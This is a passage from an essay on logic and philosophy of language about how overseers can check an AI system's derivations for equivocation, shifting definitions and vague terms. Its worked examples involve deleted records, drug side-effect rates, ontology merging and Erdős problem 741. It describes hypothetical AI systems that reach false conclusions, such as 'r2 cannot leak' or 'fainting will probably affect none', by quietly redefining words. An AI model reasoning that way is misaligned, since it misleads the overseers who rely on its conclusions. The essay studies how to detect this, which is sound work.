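Others say that Peter tacitly assumes that the two singers are the same person, which would again make his argument valid with a false premise. Boghossian objects that Peter can't knowingly assume this, because he doesn't know that he has two concepts to connect. If he tried to state the assumption, he would say something like "Pavarotti is Pavarotti". Faria adds that an identity premise leads to a regress. The premise uses the names again, so we would need further premises to guarantee that they mean the same there as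 in the rest of the argument. The philosopher Ted Parent accepts the regress and thinks it may be harmless.

The regress is also a reason for caution about bridge premises. An AI system's assurance that deleted records are deleted would be useless to the officer. The bridge "whatever has left the index is unrecoverable" is helpful because it describes the two senses of "deleted" in different words, and the officer can investigate each. Those words might also shift in meaning, but the officer can eventually inspect a tape.

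Faria and Roy Sorensen accept that Peter equivocates and say that he is unlucky. Whether we reason validly depends partly on circumstances outside our control, as the results of our actions do. In Faria's everyday example, you meet a friendly golden retriever in your neighbour's garden and see a restless one there a few days later. You conclude that some dog in the neighbourhood is both friendly and restless, but there were two dogs. If you knew that your neighbour breeds golden retrievers, you should have considered that possibility. Peter has a better excuse, because the story leaves him no evidence to find, such as a plane ticket.

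An AI system could be in Peter's position. Boghossian notes that if the experts around us determine what our words mean, we will acquire two concepts for one word whenever we drift between communities that use it differently. Language models learn from the writing of many communities. Philosophers may disagree about whether externalism applies to models, but either way, an AI system's sincere statement that it has used a word in one sense throughout is weak evidence that it has.

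As with Suzy's "billion", the overseer can trace each premise to its source without settling the philosophical dispute. Unlike Peter, an AI system can usually provide that source, such as the log, manual or database behind each sentence, and the overseer should ask for it.

### One concept for two things

Peter has two concepts that he expresses with one word, but a reasoner may instead have a single concept that treats two things as one. The philosopher Joseph Camp's book *Confusion* (2002) is about this. His example is Fred, who keeps an ant colony with two big ants, takes them for one ant, and calls it Charley. Camp denies that Fred's "Charley" is ambiguous. He argues that Fred's claims about Charley are neither true nor false, but that Fred can still reason validly or invalidly with them.

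MacFarlane, in *The Logic of Confusion*, agrees that Fred doesn't equivocate and explains why with a common metaphor. Someone who equivocates has two file folders and puts papers in the wrong one. Fred has a single folder containing papers about two ants. An AI system would be like Fred if it treated two customers named Anna Smith as one. Asking it which Anna Smith it meant wouldn't help, because it doesn't have two meanings to choose between.

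If Fred's claims aren't true or false, we need another way to test his reasoning. Camp imagines two authorities who can tell the ants apart. One takes "Charley" to be the first ant and the other takes it to be the second. Each answers yes, no or no opinion to each of Fred's simple claims, so a claim can get only yes, only no, both or neither. An argument is valid if its conclusion gets a yes whenever all its premises do, and gets a no only when at least one premise does.

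Suppose the first ant is in the tunnel and the second isn't. Fred has seen the first ant there, so he accepts "Charley is in the tunnel or the queen is dead". He has seen the second ant elsewhere, so he also accepts "Charley is not in the tunnel". He concludes that the queen is dead, although she is healthy. Camp's test rejects this argument because each premise gets a yes from one authority and the conclusion gets none.

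But the test allows other mistakes. Suppose the first ant is carrying a leaf and the second has a damaged leg. Camp's rules assign both yes and no to "Charley is carrying a leaf and Charley has a damaged leg", and so allow Fred to infer this sentence from its two halves. Both authorities would reject the sentence if asked, since neither ant fits the description. MacFarlane points out this anomaly. He also dislikes that the test rejects the argument about the queen, since the argument's form is valid in ordinary logic and Camp wanted to count Fred's reasoning as valid wherever ours would be.

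MacFarlane tentatively suggests evaluating Fred's arguments from one perspective at a time. An argument is valid if its conclusion is true from every perspective that makes all its premises true. Both of Fred's arguments are valid by this test, but neither supports its conclusion, because no perspective makes both of its premises true. This approach is very close to the rule that an overseer must accept all the premises on a single reading. It works even when the reasoner can't supply the readings, as long as somebody else can tell the ants apart.

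### How far models' concepts match ours

We can't yet compare an AI system's ontology with ours directly, but there is some evidence about particular concepts. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people need new words for machines' concepts. If researchers find something in a model that responds to positive and negative reviews, Hewitt and his co-authors would rather call it sentiment with a subscript M, for "machine", than just "sentiment". The subscript is a reminder that it probably differs from our concept in ways nobody has yet worked out. Labeling concepts this way would also help an overseer, and new words can guard against logical errors.

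The paper assumes, without trying to prove it, that people and machines have different concepts. Its best example comes from chess. Researchers extracted concepts from AlphaZero, a program that plays better than any human, and taught them to four top grandmasters. The concepts were new to the grandmasters, who were able to learn them. This supports the claim that machines have concepts we lack, and suggests that people can close some of the gaps.

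In a later experiment, described in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) taught new words to a small language model, Gemma-3-4B-IT. They added each word to the model's vocabulary and trained only the numbers that represent it. Each training example used the new word to ask for a certain kind of answer, such as a single-sentence or flattering one, and then showed an answer of that kind. Across seven such concepts, using the new word moved the model's behaviour on average 92% of the way from its default to that of the training examples.

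They then asked the model what the new words meant, and tested its descriptions by putting them into requests in place of the words. On average the longer descriptions moved the behaviour 83% of the way, but some were poor. One new word, which made the model use "like" very often, moved the behaviour 103% of the way, while the model's description of it moved the behaviour only 32%. So a model can use a word consistently and still explain it badly, which is a problem for an overseer who relies on the explanation.

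In an informal test, Hewitt and colleagues asked the model for synonyms of the word that produced single-sentence answers, and it gave "lack". An English speaker would not guess what a "lack answer" is, but requesting one cut the model's average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. It also worked on a different and larger model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, whose median answer fell from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. The test involved instructions rather than arguments, but it shows that an ordinary English word can affect models in ways its dictionary definition would not predict. It also shows that comparing two models may not reveal a difference between how people and models interpret a word, because both models may interpret it the same way.

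A model can also explain a word correctly and then misuse it. When we test people, we assume that anyone who answers certain key questions correctly has understood the concept, because people misunderstand concepts in only a few predictable ways. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) represent an understanding of a concept as a function f that sorts examples into valid and invalid, and call the correct function f*. A set of key questions is a "keystone" if any person whose f agrees with f* on those questions agrees with it everywhere. A model has "potemkin understanding" if it gets the keystone right but its f still differs from f*.

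They used definitions as the keystone. Seven models defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. The models then had to apply the concepts they had defined correctly:

| Task | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Decide whether something is an example of the concept | 0.55 |
| Produce an example that meets given conditions | 0.40 |
| Edit something so that it is or isn't an example | 0.40 |

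The first rate uses a scale on which 1 means guessing, so 0.55 corresponds to a wrong answer on a little over a quarter of the yes-or-no questions. The models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now far behind the best systems, so current rates may be much lower. Even if they are, a correct definition may still not show how an AI system will use a word.

It is less clear that these failures show a difference in meaning. In one example, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote lines that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that they didn't. A person who did this might just be bad at rhyming. Mancoridis and colleagues think the models' concepts are often incoherent, not merely wrong. If so, an overseer has more to worry about than a system that always uses "gone" in the same odd way. A system that classifies the same record differently from one step to the next may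 equivocate within a single derivation.

### Do human concepts translate at all?

All of this assumes that a good map c exists. John Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, thinks it probably does. He favours the natural abstraction hypothesis, roughly the view that the structure of the world leads very different minds to learn many of the same concepts. If this is right, most human concepts have a faithful and reasonably short translation into a powerful AI system's ontology.

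Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, expects such systems to have deeply alien concepts. In an extreme version that Wentworth describes, a faithful translation of a human concept might be too long to fit inside the system. The system then couldn't robustly follow even the instruction to do what we mean, because it couldn't represent what we mean. Likewise, it could accept an overseer's premise without being able to represent what the overseer meant by it. Wentworth puts the chance that Yudkowsky is basically right at about 10–20%.

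The disagreement is mainly about concepts that depend on the mind that has them. In what seems to be his own reply to the post, Yudkowsky says he wouldn't be surprised if an AI system had a recognisable concept of electrons, because electrons are part of the world that everyone has to predict. He expects much larger differences in concepts like "easy to understand", since what is easy depends on who is trying. Another commenter answers that a system which predicts people well will need to represent human values and ways of thinking, because people's behaviour depends on them. That seems plausible, although a system could represent a human concept and still use its own when it reasons.

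People also disagree about whether progress will solve the problem. Some expect models' concepts to converge on ours as the models improve, and models have become far better at using human language. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim reply that the gap may have narrowed while machines were catching up with us, but will probably widen as they overtake us. The evidence so far doesn't settle this. Models could succeed at ordinary conversation on either view, because the difference between c and a slightly wrong translation may appear only in unusual cases.

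If Yudkowsky is right about which concepts are most at risk, the officer should worry more about "unrecoverable" than about "disk" and "index". Whether a record is recoverable depends on how much effort and skill we imagine someone using, and an AI system may measure both very differently from a person. "Safe" and "acceptable" are probably at even greater risk, and they are the words overseers most often want in a conclusion.

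## How far accepted premises fix the meaning of their words

Even if the AI system agreed with everything the officer accepts about deleted records, that wouldn't show that the two mean the same thing by "deleted". The officer could write all of it down as a list, and every sentence on the list may be true on both of their readings. Logicians have a test for whether a list of premises allows two such readings.

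### Two readings that fit every premise

Suppose the company has only three records, r1, r2 and r3. Only r1 is in the index. A backup tape holds r2, and nobody has a copy of r3 any more. The officer and the AI system agree on all this, and on two premises:

- Deleted records are not in the index.
- Deleted records cannot leak.

Suppose also, although neither of them has mentioned it, that the tape is in a vault no thief could open, so only r1 can leak. The two meanings of "deleted" then give these results:

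| Record | In the index | On a backup | Can leak | Deleted (removed from the index) | Deleted (unrecoverable) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r1 | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| r2 | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| r3 | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Record r2 is recoverable because the company can open its own vault. Both premises are true on both readings, so the officer and the AI system could keep agreeing on the premises while disagreeing about r2.

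This is an example of Padoa's method, which the Italian mathematician Alessandro Padoa described in 1900. To show that some premises don't define a word, we look for two models, each consisting of some things and a meaning for every word. All the premises must be true in both models. The word in question must apply to different things in the two models, while every other word applies to the same things in both. If the premises defined "deleted" in terms of the index, backups and leaks, we could use the middle columns of the table to work out which records are deleted. Those columns are the same for both readings, so r2 would have to be deleted on both readings or on neither.

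Adding premises doesn't always fix a word's meaning. Hodges (2007), in *Tarski on Padoa's method*, considers two relations between points on a line, being equally far apart and lying between. He takes as premises every truth about these relations that we can state in first-order logic, in which "all" and "some" range over things but not over their properties. Even these premises don't define "between" in terms of equal distance.

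We can see why in a smaller version that uses only numbers of the form a + b√2, where a and b are rational. Suppose someone flips the sign of b in every number before judging what lies between what. For this person, 1 isn't between 0 and √2, because √2 has become −√2. But flipping the sign keeps equal distances equal, so this person and an ordinary speaker would agree on every sentence about distance and betweenness that doesn't name particular numbers.

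### When premises do settle a word

The Dutch logician Evert Willem Beth was thinking about Padoa's method when he arrived at his definability theorem, which he published in 1953. It concerns premises that leave no freedom, so that once we know what every other word applies to, we also know what the word in question applies to. Beth proved that if such premises are first-order, they imply an explicit definition of the word. In the notation of van Benthem (2026), in *Definability and Interpolation in Philosophy*, they imply

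∀x(P(x) ↔ φ(x)),

where P is the word and φ is a formula that doesn't contain P.

So for first-order premises there is always either a definition or a pair of models that shows there isn't one. An overseer could ask an AI system to produce whichever exists. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008), Beth's theorem fails in second-order logic, where "all" can also range over properties.

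The definition may be hard to spot, as in this example adapted from the same entry. Suppose that G applies to 0 exactly if it applies to 0 or to 1, to 1 exactly if it applies to neither, and to nothing else. These conditions have only one solution, although they look circular. If G applied to neither number, it would have to apply to 1, which is a contradiction. So G applies to at least one of them, and therefore to 0. It then can't apply to 1, so "G" means "is 0".

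The officer could add the premise that a record is deleted if and only if it is neither in the index nor on a backup. Then "deleted" can apply only to r3. But this premise fixes the meaning of "deleted" only relative to the meanings of "index" and "backup". If the officer counts a copy on an employee's laptop as a backup and the AI system doesn't, they may still disagree about which records are deleted.

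### A definition that proves too much

The freedom in "deleted" does no harm while a derivation uses only accepted premises and formal steps. The trouble begins when the AI system settles the word by itself. Suppose it again adds a definition:

- "Deleted" means not in the index.

The system can now argue that r2 isn't in the index, so r2 is deleted, so r2 cannot leak. This conclusion happens to be true if the tape is in a vault, but the premises contain nothing about a vault. If the tape is instead in an unlocked storeroom and "deleted" covers only r3, everything the officer accepted is still true, but r2 can leak. The accepted premises therefore don't imply that r2 cannot leak, and the system could prove that conclusion only by adding the definition of "deleted".

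What gives this definition away is that the conclusion doesn't contain the word "deleted". It is about a tape and a thief, and a decision about how to use a word can't make a tape safe. Logicians traditionally require definitions to follow two rules:

- **Eliminability:** for every sentence that contains the defined word, there must be an equivalent sentence that doesn't.
- **Non-creativity:** the definition must not let us prove any sentence without the defined word that we couldn't prove before.

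The AI system's definition follows the rule of eliminability, since we can always replace "deleted" with "not in the index", but it breaks the rule of non-creativity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which calls the second rule conservativeness, gives the more obvious example that nobody can make Mercury larger than Venus by stipulation.

The same idea applies to any sentences we add to a theory, whether or not we call them definitions. In *Conservative Extensions in Guarded and Two-Variable Fragments*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2017) call an extension conservative if every consequence we can state in the old vocabulary already followed from the old premises. We can often show this by taking an arbitrary situation in which the old premises are true and finding a meaning for the new word that makes the new sentences true as well.

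To apply this test to "deleted", we start with only the facts about the index and the backup. Adding the officer's two premises gives a conservative extension, because in any situation we could let "deleted" apply to nothing, and both premises would be true. Adding only the AI system's definition also gives a conservative extension, because we could let "deleted" apply to whatever isn't in the index. But if we add all three sentences, they imply that r2 cannot leak. The officer might approve the premises one month and the definition the next, each time thinking they were only agreeing about a word, and end up committed to a claim about the storeroom.

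### Giving the AI system's notion its own word

The AI system can avoid this problem by using a new word. Suppose it defines "delisted" as "not in the index" and keeps the existing meaning of "deleted". The new word can't help prove anything about tapes that the premises didn't already imply, so it can't lead from true premises to a false conclusion about them.

Botoeva, Konev and colleagues (2018), in *Inseparability and Conservative Extensions of Description Logic Ontologies*, give a short proof that also works here. If a sentence doesn't contain "delisted" and doesn't follow from the accepted premises, as might be the case with "r2 cannot leak", then there is a situation in which the premises are true and the sentence is false. The definition is also true in that situation if "delisted" applies to exactly the records that aren't in the index. Applying the word this way leaves the premises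 true and the sentence false, because none of them contains "delisted". The sentence therefore doesn't follow from the premises and the definition together either.

The AI system can still prove that r2 is delisted. To conclude from this that "r2 cannot leak", it needs another premise, such as "Delisted records are deleted" or "Delisted records cannot leak". The officer doesn't have to suspect an equivocation beforehand, because the argument has a gap until somebody states this bridge premise.

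A defined word must be new to the premises, and its definition must use only words already in use. If the word is a name, the traditional rules also require a proof that exactly one thing fits the description before anyone names it. For example, "Let T be the tape that holds r3" implies that exactly one tape holds r3, when in fact none does. Definitions in computer-checked proofs need similar care.

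An officer can still misread the definition of a new word, or start treating "delisted" as a synonym for "deleted" after a few pages. Renaming every word would also make a derivation exhausting to read, so it makes sense to save new words for terms like "deleted".

### When engineers merge vocabularies

Software engineers already run checks of this kind. In computer science, an ontology is a formal vocabulary with rules about how its terms are related, such as "every dog is an animal". To combine data from two organisations, engineers often merge the organisations' ontologies by adding links between the terms, which work like bridge premises. The engineers don't want these links to change what either ontology implies about its own terms.

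Prudhomme, De Colle and colleagues (2024), in *A semantic approach to mapping the Provenance Ontology to Basic Formal Ontology*, give an example of how this can go wrong. The Provenance Ontology, used to record where data came from, has the terms "entity" and "agent". Basic Formal Ontology, a much more general vocabulary, has the term "continuant". Suppose an engineer links them by stating that entities are the same things as continuants and that every agent is a continuant. Together, these links imply that every agent is an entity, which the Provenance Ontology alone doesn't imply.

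These added claims can be numerous and hard to notice. In *Consistency Is Not Coherence*, Rovai (2026) studied an expert's list of links between two data standards, one for British defence and security and one for the country's planned network of "digital twins". He treated 13 of the links as exact equivalences and merged the standards. The result contained no contradiction, so it would have passed the check that engineers usually run. But it implied 218 new claims of the form "every A is a B" within the defence standard's own vocabulary, including that every investigation is a state. It also implied that 100 of the defence standard's categories, such as "witness", could not have any members. Weakening a single link made it possible for all 100 to have members again.

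The two standards also share the word "event". In the defence standard, an event takes time and has participants, while in the other it is an instantaneous boundary with no participants. Two matching programs and two language models wrongly treated the two senses as equivalent.

Human review helps, but it isn't enough. A later paper, *From Certified Pairs to a Certified Hub* (Rovai, 2026), tested links that software had proposed between the defence standard and other vocabularies. The raw links produced 526 new claims of this kind, and human review alone left 73. An automatic procedure that compared the terms' positions in the two vocabularies removed all 526, mostly by weakening "is the same as" to "is a kind of". But it missed some words with two meanings, which the reviewer caught. One was "element", which means a part of a building in one vocabulary and something far more general in the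 other.

Even links that had passed both checks could fail in combination. When Rovai merged three building vocabularies with the defence standard, five categories could no longer have any members because "floor" had different meanings in two of the vocabularies. The difference showed up only once a third was present. By analogy, an overseer who accepts many derivations from an AI system over the years should check a new definition against everything they have accepted that uses the word, not just the current derivation.

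### What a check can miss

No procedure can determine, for every set of first-order premises, whether an addition is conservative. Jung and colleagues prove the same for some much weaker logics. They also identify a logic in which a procedure exists, but in the worst case its running time grows roughly as 2 to the power of 2ⁿ, where n is the length of the premises. Engineers therefore use weaker checks. Prudhomme and colleagues look only for new claims of the form "every A is a B". Rovai does the same, and points out that finding none rules out only that kind of change.

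A check can also miss a consequence that its language can't express. Suppose the officer accepts that every record has a copy. The AI system then introduces the word "primary" and adds that every record has a primary copy and a copy that isn't primary. It follows that every record has at least two copies, which may well be false. A check in a logic that can't count would find nothing new here, as an example in Botoeva and colleagues' survey shows.

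These results are less discouraging for an overseer than they sound. Defining a new word in terms of old ones is conservative by its form, so nobody needs to check that it is. To show that a particular conclusion depends on a suspicious definition, the officer needs only one countermodel, like the unlocked storeroom.

A bigger difficulty is that the officer's beliefs aren't a finite list of first-order sentences. If someone asked whether a record on a backup tape is deleted, the officer would say no, although this wasn't one of the two premises. So the officer's meaning is more definite than the premises suggest. But the AI system's derivation can use only what somebody has written down, so it helps to show the officer both readings from the table and ask which is right. The answer supplies a new premise, "Records on a backup are not deleted". This doesn't define "deleted" completely, since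 the word could still apply either to r3 or to nothing, but it exposes the AI system's definition, which now contradicts what the officer accepts. If a word is vague, the officer may have no answer, and then somebody has to decide how to make the word more precise.

### Putnam's argument

Padoa's method tests whether the meaning of one word can vary while the meanings of all the others stay fixed. The philosopher Hilary Putnam let them all vary together in his model-theoretic argument, and concluded that no set of sentences, however complete, can determine what its words refer to.

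One version of the argument, applied to the three records, swaps r1 and r3 in the meaning of every word. The name "r1" now refers to r3, and "in the index" applies to r3 and not to r1. "r1 is in the index" is still true, but it is now about r3. Every other sentence about the three records also keeps its truth value. Putnam's example, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Challenges to Metaphysical Realism* presents it, reinterprets "cat" to refer to cherries in the actual world and "mat" to refer to trees. He chose what the words refer to in other possible worlds so that "A cat is on a mat" keeps its original truth value in every possible world.

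The natural reply is that our contact with things, as well as the sentences we accept, helps fix what our words refer to. People see cats, feed them and teach children the word "cat" by pointing at them rather than at cherries. On this view, "cat" refers to cats partly because cats cause us to use it. Putnam answered that this is "just more theory". If we add the sentence "'Cat' refers to whatever stands in the right causal relation to our use of it", someone can reinterpret "causal relation" along with everything else so that the new sentence is also true.

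David Lewis and Michael Devitt replied that this misunderstands the proposal. The causal relation itself fixes the reference of "cat", not a sentence about that relation. A reading can make the sentence true by changing what "causal" means, but that doesn't connect the word to cherries in the way our word is connected to cats. This seems logically right to me, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most philosophers appear to side with Lewis, though some later defences of Putnam remain unresolved.

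An overseer can worry less about Putnam's readings than a philosopher might. If an AI system used all its words in the swapped way, every sentence would have the same truth value for the system as for the officer, so the swap would never lead the officer to accept a falsehood. The dangerous readings are those that agree with the officer's on the accepted premises but differ on the conclusion, as removal from the index does in the case of r2.

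The reply to Putnam also suggests how to find those readings. Michael Dummett held that people who agree completely about how to use a statement agree about its meaning. Not everyone accepts this, but using "deleted" involves more than assenting to sentences. The officer relies on the word when deciding what to tell a customer or whether to guard a storeroom, and an AI system may rely on it when deciding whether to run a restore command. If the system calls r2 deleted and then restores it from the tape, the officer has found a difference in meaning that their shared premises did not reveal.

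## Making a vague premise precise without changing it

Asking the officer which reading of "deleted" is right helps only if there is a right answer, and often there isn't. Suppose the overseer is instead a hospital pharmacist deciding how to use a new drug, who accepts that rare side effects don't justify routine blood tests. The pharmacist may not know whether a side effect that affects 1 patient in 3,000 is rare, and more information about the drug wouldn't help, because "rare" is vague and 1 in 3,000 is a borderline case.

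Overseers' premises are full of vague words such as "safe", "reliable", "reasonable" and "soon". An AI system sometimes has to make these words more precise. For example, it needs a numerical cutoff for "rare" to apply a premise about rare side effects to measured rates. Choosing a cutoff doesn't always shift the word's meaning, but some cutoffs plainly do. Defining "rare" as "affecting fewer than half of all patients" would shift it, since nobody who accepted the premise took the word to mean that.

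### Admissible precisifications

Philosophers call a way of making a vague word exact a precisification. *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (Fine, 1975) gives the best-known account of which precisifications are legitimate, and it treats vagueness as a gap in meaning. In one of Fine's artificial examples, a number is "nice" if it is greater than 15 and not nice if it is less than 13, which leaves 13, 14 and 15 undecided. An ambiguous word, by contrast, has too many meanings. Fine compares ambiguity to several pictures laid on top of each other, and vagueness to an unfinished picture with notes in the margin about how to complete it.

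The notes rule out some completions, and Fine calls the remaining ones admissible. An admissible completion keeps the clear cases, so every admissible completion of "bald" counts Yul Brynner as bald. It also respects penumbral connections, Fine's term for logical links that hold even among borderline cases. Some of these concern a single word. If we count Herbert, a borderline case, as bald, we must also count a man with fewer hairs as bald. Others connect different words. If we count a blob on the border between pink and red as red, we can't also count it as pink.

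Because of these links, we can't simply add "indefinite" to true and false as a third truth value. Suppose the blob is also a borderline case of "small". "The blob is pink and small" is indefinite, but "The blob is pink and red" is false. Each sentence joins two indefinite claims with "and", so no rule that considers only the truth values of the parts can get both right. Fine's solution is to consider all the ways of completing the picture. Let Π be the set of admissible precisifications that settle every case. A sentence is then

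- true if it is true on every precisification in Π,
- false if it is false on every precisification in Π, and
- neither true nor false otherwise.

This view is called supervaluationism. Its supporters often call a sentence "supertrue" if it is true on every precisification in Π. Fine writes that "truth is secured if it does not turn upon what one means".

The account also explains how sharpening a word differs from changing its meaning. A sentence that was true before we sharpened its words was already true on every admissible precisification, so it stays true whichever one we choose. Only sentences that were neither true nor false can gain a truth value. Admissible sharpening is therefore safe for an overseer whose accepted premises were true, but it can make a premise false if that premise was true only on some precisifications.

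### "Rare" side effects

Suppose the pharmacist accepts any threshold for "rare" from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. A side effect is rare at threshold t if the proportion of patients it affects is at most t. Trials of the drug found seizures in 1 patient in 20,000, fainting in 1 in 3,000, and a rash in 1 in 200.

| Sentence | Thresholds that make it true |
|---|---|
| Seizures are rare | All |
| Fainting is rare | Only those from 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
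| The rash is rare | None |
| If fainting is rare, so are seizures | All |
| Fainting is rare or it isn't | All |
| At least two of the three side effects are rare | Only those from 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 1,000 |

An AI system can use the sentences that hold on all thresholds without choosing a threshold. Each precisification in Π is a uniform reading, so the guarantee for formal steps applies to it. Therefore, if all the steps of a derivation are formal and its premises are true on every admissible precisification, its conclusion is also true on every admissible precisification.

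Now suppose the hospital expects to give the drug to 5,000 patients next year, and the AI system argues:

- A rare side effect will probably affect none of our patients next year.
- Fainting is a rare side effect of this drug.
- Therefore, fainting will probably affect none of our patients next year.

The system takes "rare" to mean at most 1 in 10,000 when it defends the premise about rare side effects in general. If patients react independently, the chance that such a side effect affects at least one of the 5,000 patients is at most 1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 39%. The system takes "rare" to mean at most 1 in 1,000 when it defends the premise about fainting. The pharmacist would accept either threshold. But fainting affects 1 in 3,000 patients, so the chance that at least one of the 5,000 faints is 1 − (2999/3000)⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 81%, and the conclusion is false.

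Changing the threshold can't make the conclusion true, because the conclusion doesn't contain the word "rare". The general premise is true only if the threshold is stricter than about 1 in 7,200, and the fainting premise is true only if it is 1 in 3,000 or looser. No threshold makes both premises true, just as no single meaning of "deleted" made both of the officer's premises acceptable. The AI system can't defend its derivation by showing that each of its choices was admissible.

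Fine thinks that a well-known objection to his own theory makes a similar mistake by equivocating on the word "true". On his theory, the sentence "Herbert is bald or Herbert is not bald" is true. The objector says that one half of a true "or" sentence must be true, so Herbert can't be a borderline case. Fine replies that if "true" means true on every precisification, the whole sentence can be true without either half being true. If it means true on one particular precisification, then one half is true, but Herbert can still be a borderline case.

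We might relax the standard and let the AI system use premises that are true on nearly all precisifications. According to a letter discussed in *Lewis on Williamson* (Nolan 2018), David Lewis held a similar view about ordinary assertion, that a cooperative speaker should aim to say things that are supertrue or near enough. But suppose there are just ten admissible thresholds: 1 in 1,000, 1 in 2,000, and so on up to 1 in 10,000. "The threshold is not 1 in 4,000" is true on nine of the ten precisifications, and so is the matching sentence about each of the other thresholds. If the pharmacist accepts all ten sentences, together they imply that none of these is the threshold, which is false on every precisification.

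Lewis accepted a consequence of this kind for heaps of sand and didn't seem worried by it. It may well be harmless in conversation, where we rarely combine many such claims, but derivations routinely combine premises. If each of k premises fails on at most a fraction ε of the precisifications, we can be sure only that all k hold together on at least a fraction 1 − kε of them. With ten premises that each fail on a tenth of the precisifications, there may be no precisification on which all ten hold.

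### A boundary nobody can find

Supervaluationism has rivals, and Fine himself has since presented a new approach in *The possibility of vagueness* (2017). The rival that matters most for oversight is epistemicism, which Timothy Williamson defends. On this view, "rare" already has an exact boundary, perhaps at 1 in 4,127, and its vagueness is our ignorance of where that boundary is. Nolan notes that Williamson likewise thinks some exact number of grains is the largest that doesn't make a heap, and that we can't find out which number it is, even in principle.

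If Williamson is right, the pharmacist's premise already had an exact meaning. When the AI system defines "rare" as at most 1 in 1,000, it replaces that meaning rather than filling a gap in it. On his view, almost every way of making the premise precise misses the real boundary, though some come much closer than others.

Many people find it incredible that the way we use "rare" could fix such a boundary. Williamson answers that meaning depends on use in ways too complicated for us to trace. A slightly different pattern of use would have moved the boundary without our noticing, so we can't know where it is. Supervaluationists can't easily mock this, because they also say there is a largest number of grains that doesn't make a heap. That claim is true on every precisification, but the number varies from one precisification to the next, so they deny only that any particular number is definitely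 the largest.

The pharmacist can accept that seizures are rare without deciding between these theories. If the hidden boundary lies somewhere between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, anything true on every threshold in that range is also true at the hidden boundary. The theories differ over fainting, where a supervaluationist sees choosing a threshold of 1 in 1,000 as a decision that the old meaning leaves open, while an epistemicist sees it as a guess about the old meaning that may be wrong. This is a reason to prefer conclusions that don't depend on the choice of threshold, whichever theory is correct.

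### Changing the subject

Scientists often go further than Fine's account allows and give up some clear cases. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap called this explication, the replacement of an inexact concept with a more exact one. In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), he wrote that the new concept should be similar to the old one, exact, fruitful (useful for stating general laws), and as simple as the other criteria allow. The similarity needn't be close. For example, zoologists replaced the everyday concept of a fish, which used to include whales, with one that excludes them, because they could generalize more about the animals that remained.

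Drug regulators have explicated "rare" in European drug leaflets, where a side effect is "rare" if it affects between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 people, and "very rare" if it affects fewer. This definition is exact, simple and helpful for comparing drugs. But it breaks a penumbral connection, because fainting at 1 in 3,000 counts as "rare" and seizures at 1 in 20,000 do not. Suppose the pharmacist accepts that serious side effects that aren't rare need a warning on the front of the packet. An AI system that used the leaflet definition could conclude that seizures need this warning because they are too infrequent to be "rare".

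P. F. Strawson objected in 1963 that explication changes the subject. He argued that if an ordinary concept puzzles us, an exact scientific substitute doesn't address our puzzle. He compared offering such a substitute to giving a physiology textbook to someone who says with a sigh that he wishes he understood the human heart. Carnap replied that ordinary language is like a pocketknife, useful for a hundred things, but that a special tool is better for some jobs.

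Carnap's reply is convincing about science, but Strawson's objection applies to an AI system that reuses accepted premises. A pharmacist who asks whether a drug is safe needs an answer to that question, even if there is a better one. The AI system can use the better concept under a new name, such as "leaflet-rare", as it could with "delisted".

Philosophers who want to improve our concepts, a project they call conceptual engineering, have tried to answer Strawson more directly. Herman Cappelen argues in *Fixing Language* (2018) that topics are less fine-grained than meanings. If two people call Jill "smart" by somewhat different standards, we can still report that they both said Jill is smart. A word's meaning can therefore change while its users continue to discuss the same topic. Critics complain that this doesn't tell us when a revision has gone too far. Michael Prinzing and others propose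 that a revised concept continues the old one if it serves the same purpose. But people use "rare" both to reassure patients and to decide what a hospital should prepare for, and a threshold that suits one purpose may not suit the other. Jennifer Nado doubts that conceptual engineers need to preserve the topic at all, if the new concept is more useful.

An overseer doesn't need to settle this dispute, because even if Cappelen is right, staying on the same topic isn't enough to make a derivation work. The two thresholds in the fainting argument surely concern the same topic, and the argument still led to a false conclusion.

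### Erdős problem 741

In a recent case from mathematics, the answer to a question depended on which meaning was chosen. Paul Erdős and a collaborator asked the question in 1994, and it is now number 741 on a website of Erdős's problems. Let A be a set of natural numbers, and let A + A be the set of all sums of two members of A. If A + A has positive density, can we always split A into two parts, A₁ and A₂, so that A₁ + A₁ and A₂ + A₂ both have positive density?

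The density of a set S is roughly the proportion of all numbers that belong to it. Let S(n) be how many members of S are at most n. There are several ways to turn the proportion S(n)/n into a single figure:

- Natural density is the limit of S(n)/n as n grows, if there is a limit.
- Upper density is the limit superior, roughly the highest level that S(n)/n keeps coming back to.
- Lower density is the limit inferior, roughly the lowest such level.

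For example, the proportion of integers from 1 to N that start with the digit 1 keeps swinging between about 1/9 and about 5/9 as N grows. The set of integers that start with 1 therefore has a lower density of 1/9, an upper density of 5/9, and no natural density.

Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, ran an AI agent on 353 formal statements of Erdős problems. The agent first settled problem 741 with "density" taken to mean natural density, and then settled the version the researchers had amended to use upper density. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) explain in *FrontierMath Erdős* that the agent disproved the natural-density version and proved the upper-density version, while the lower-density version remains open.

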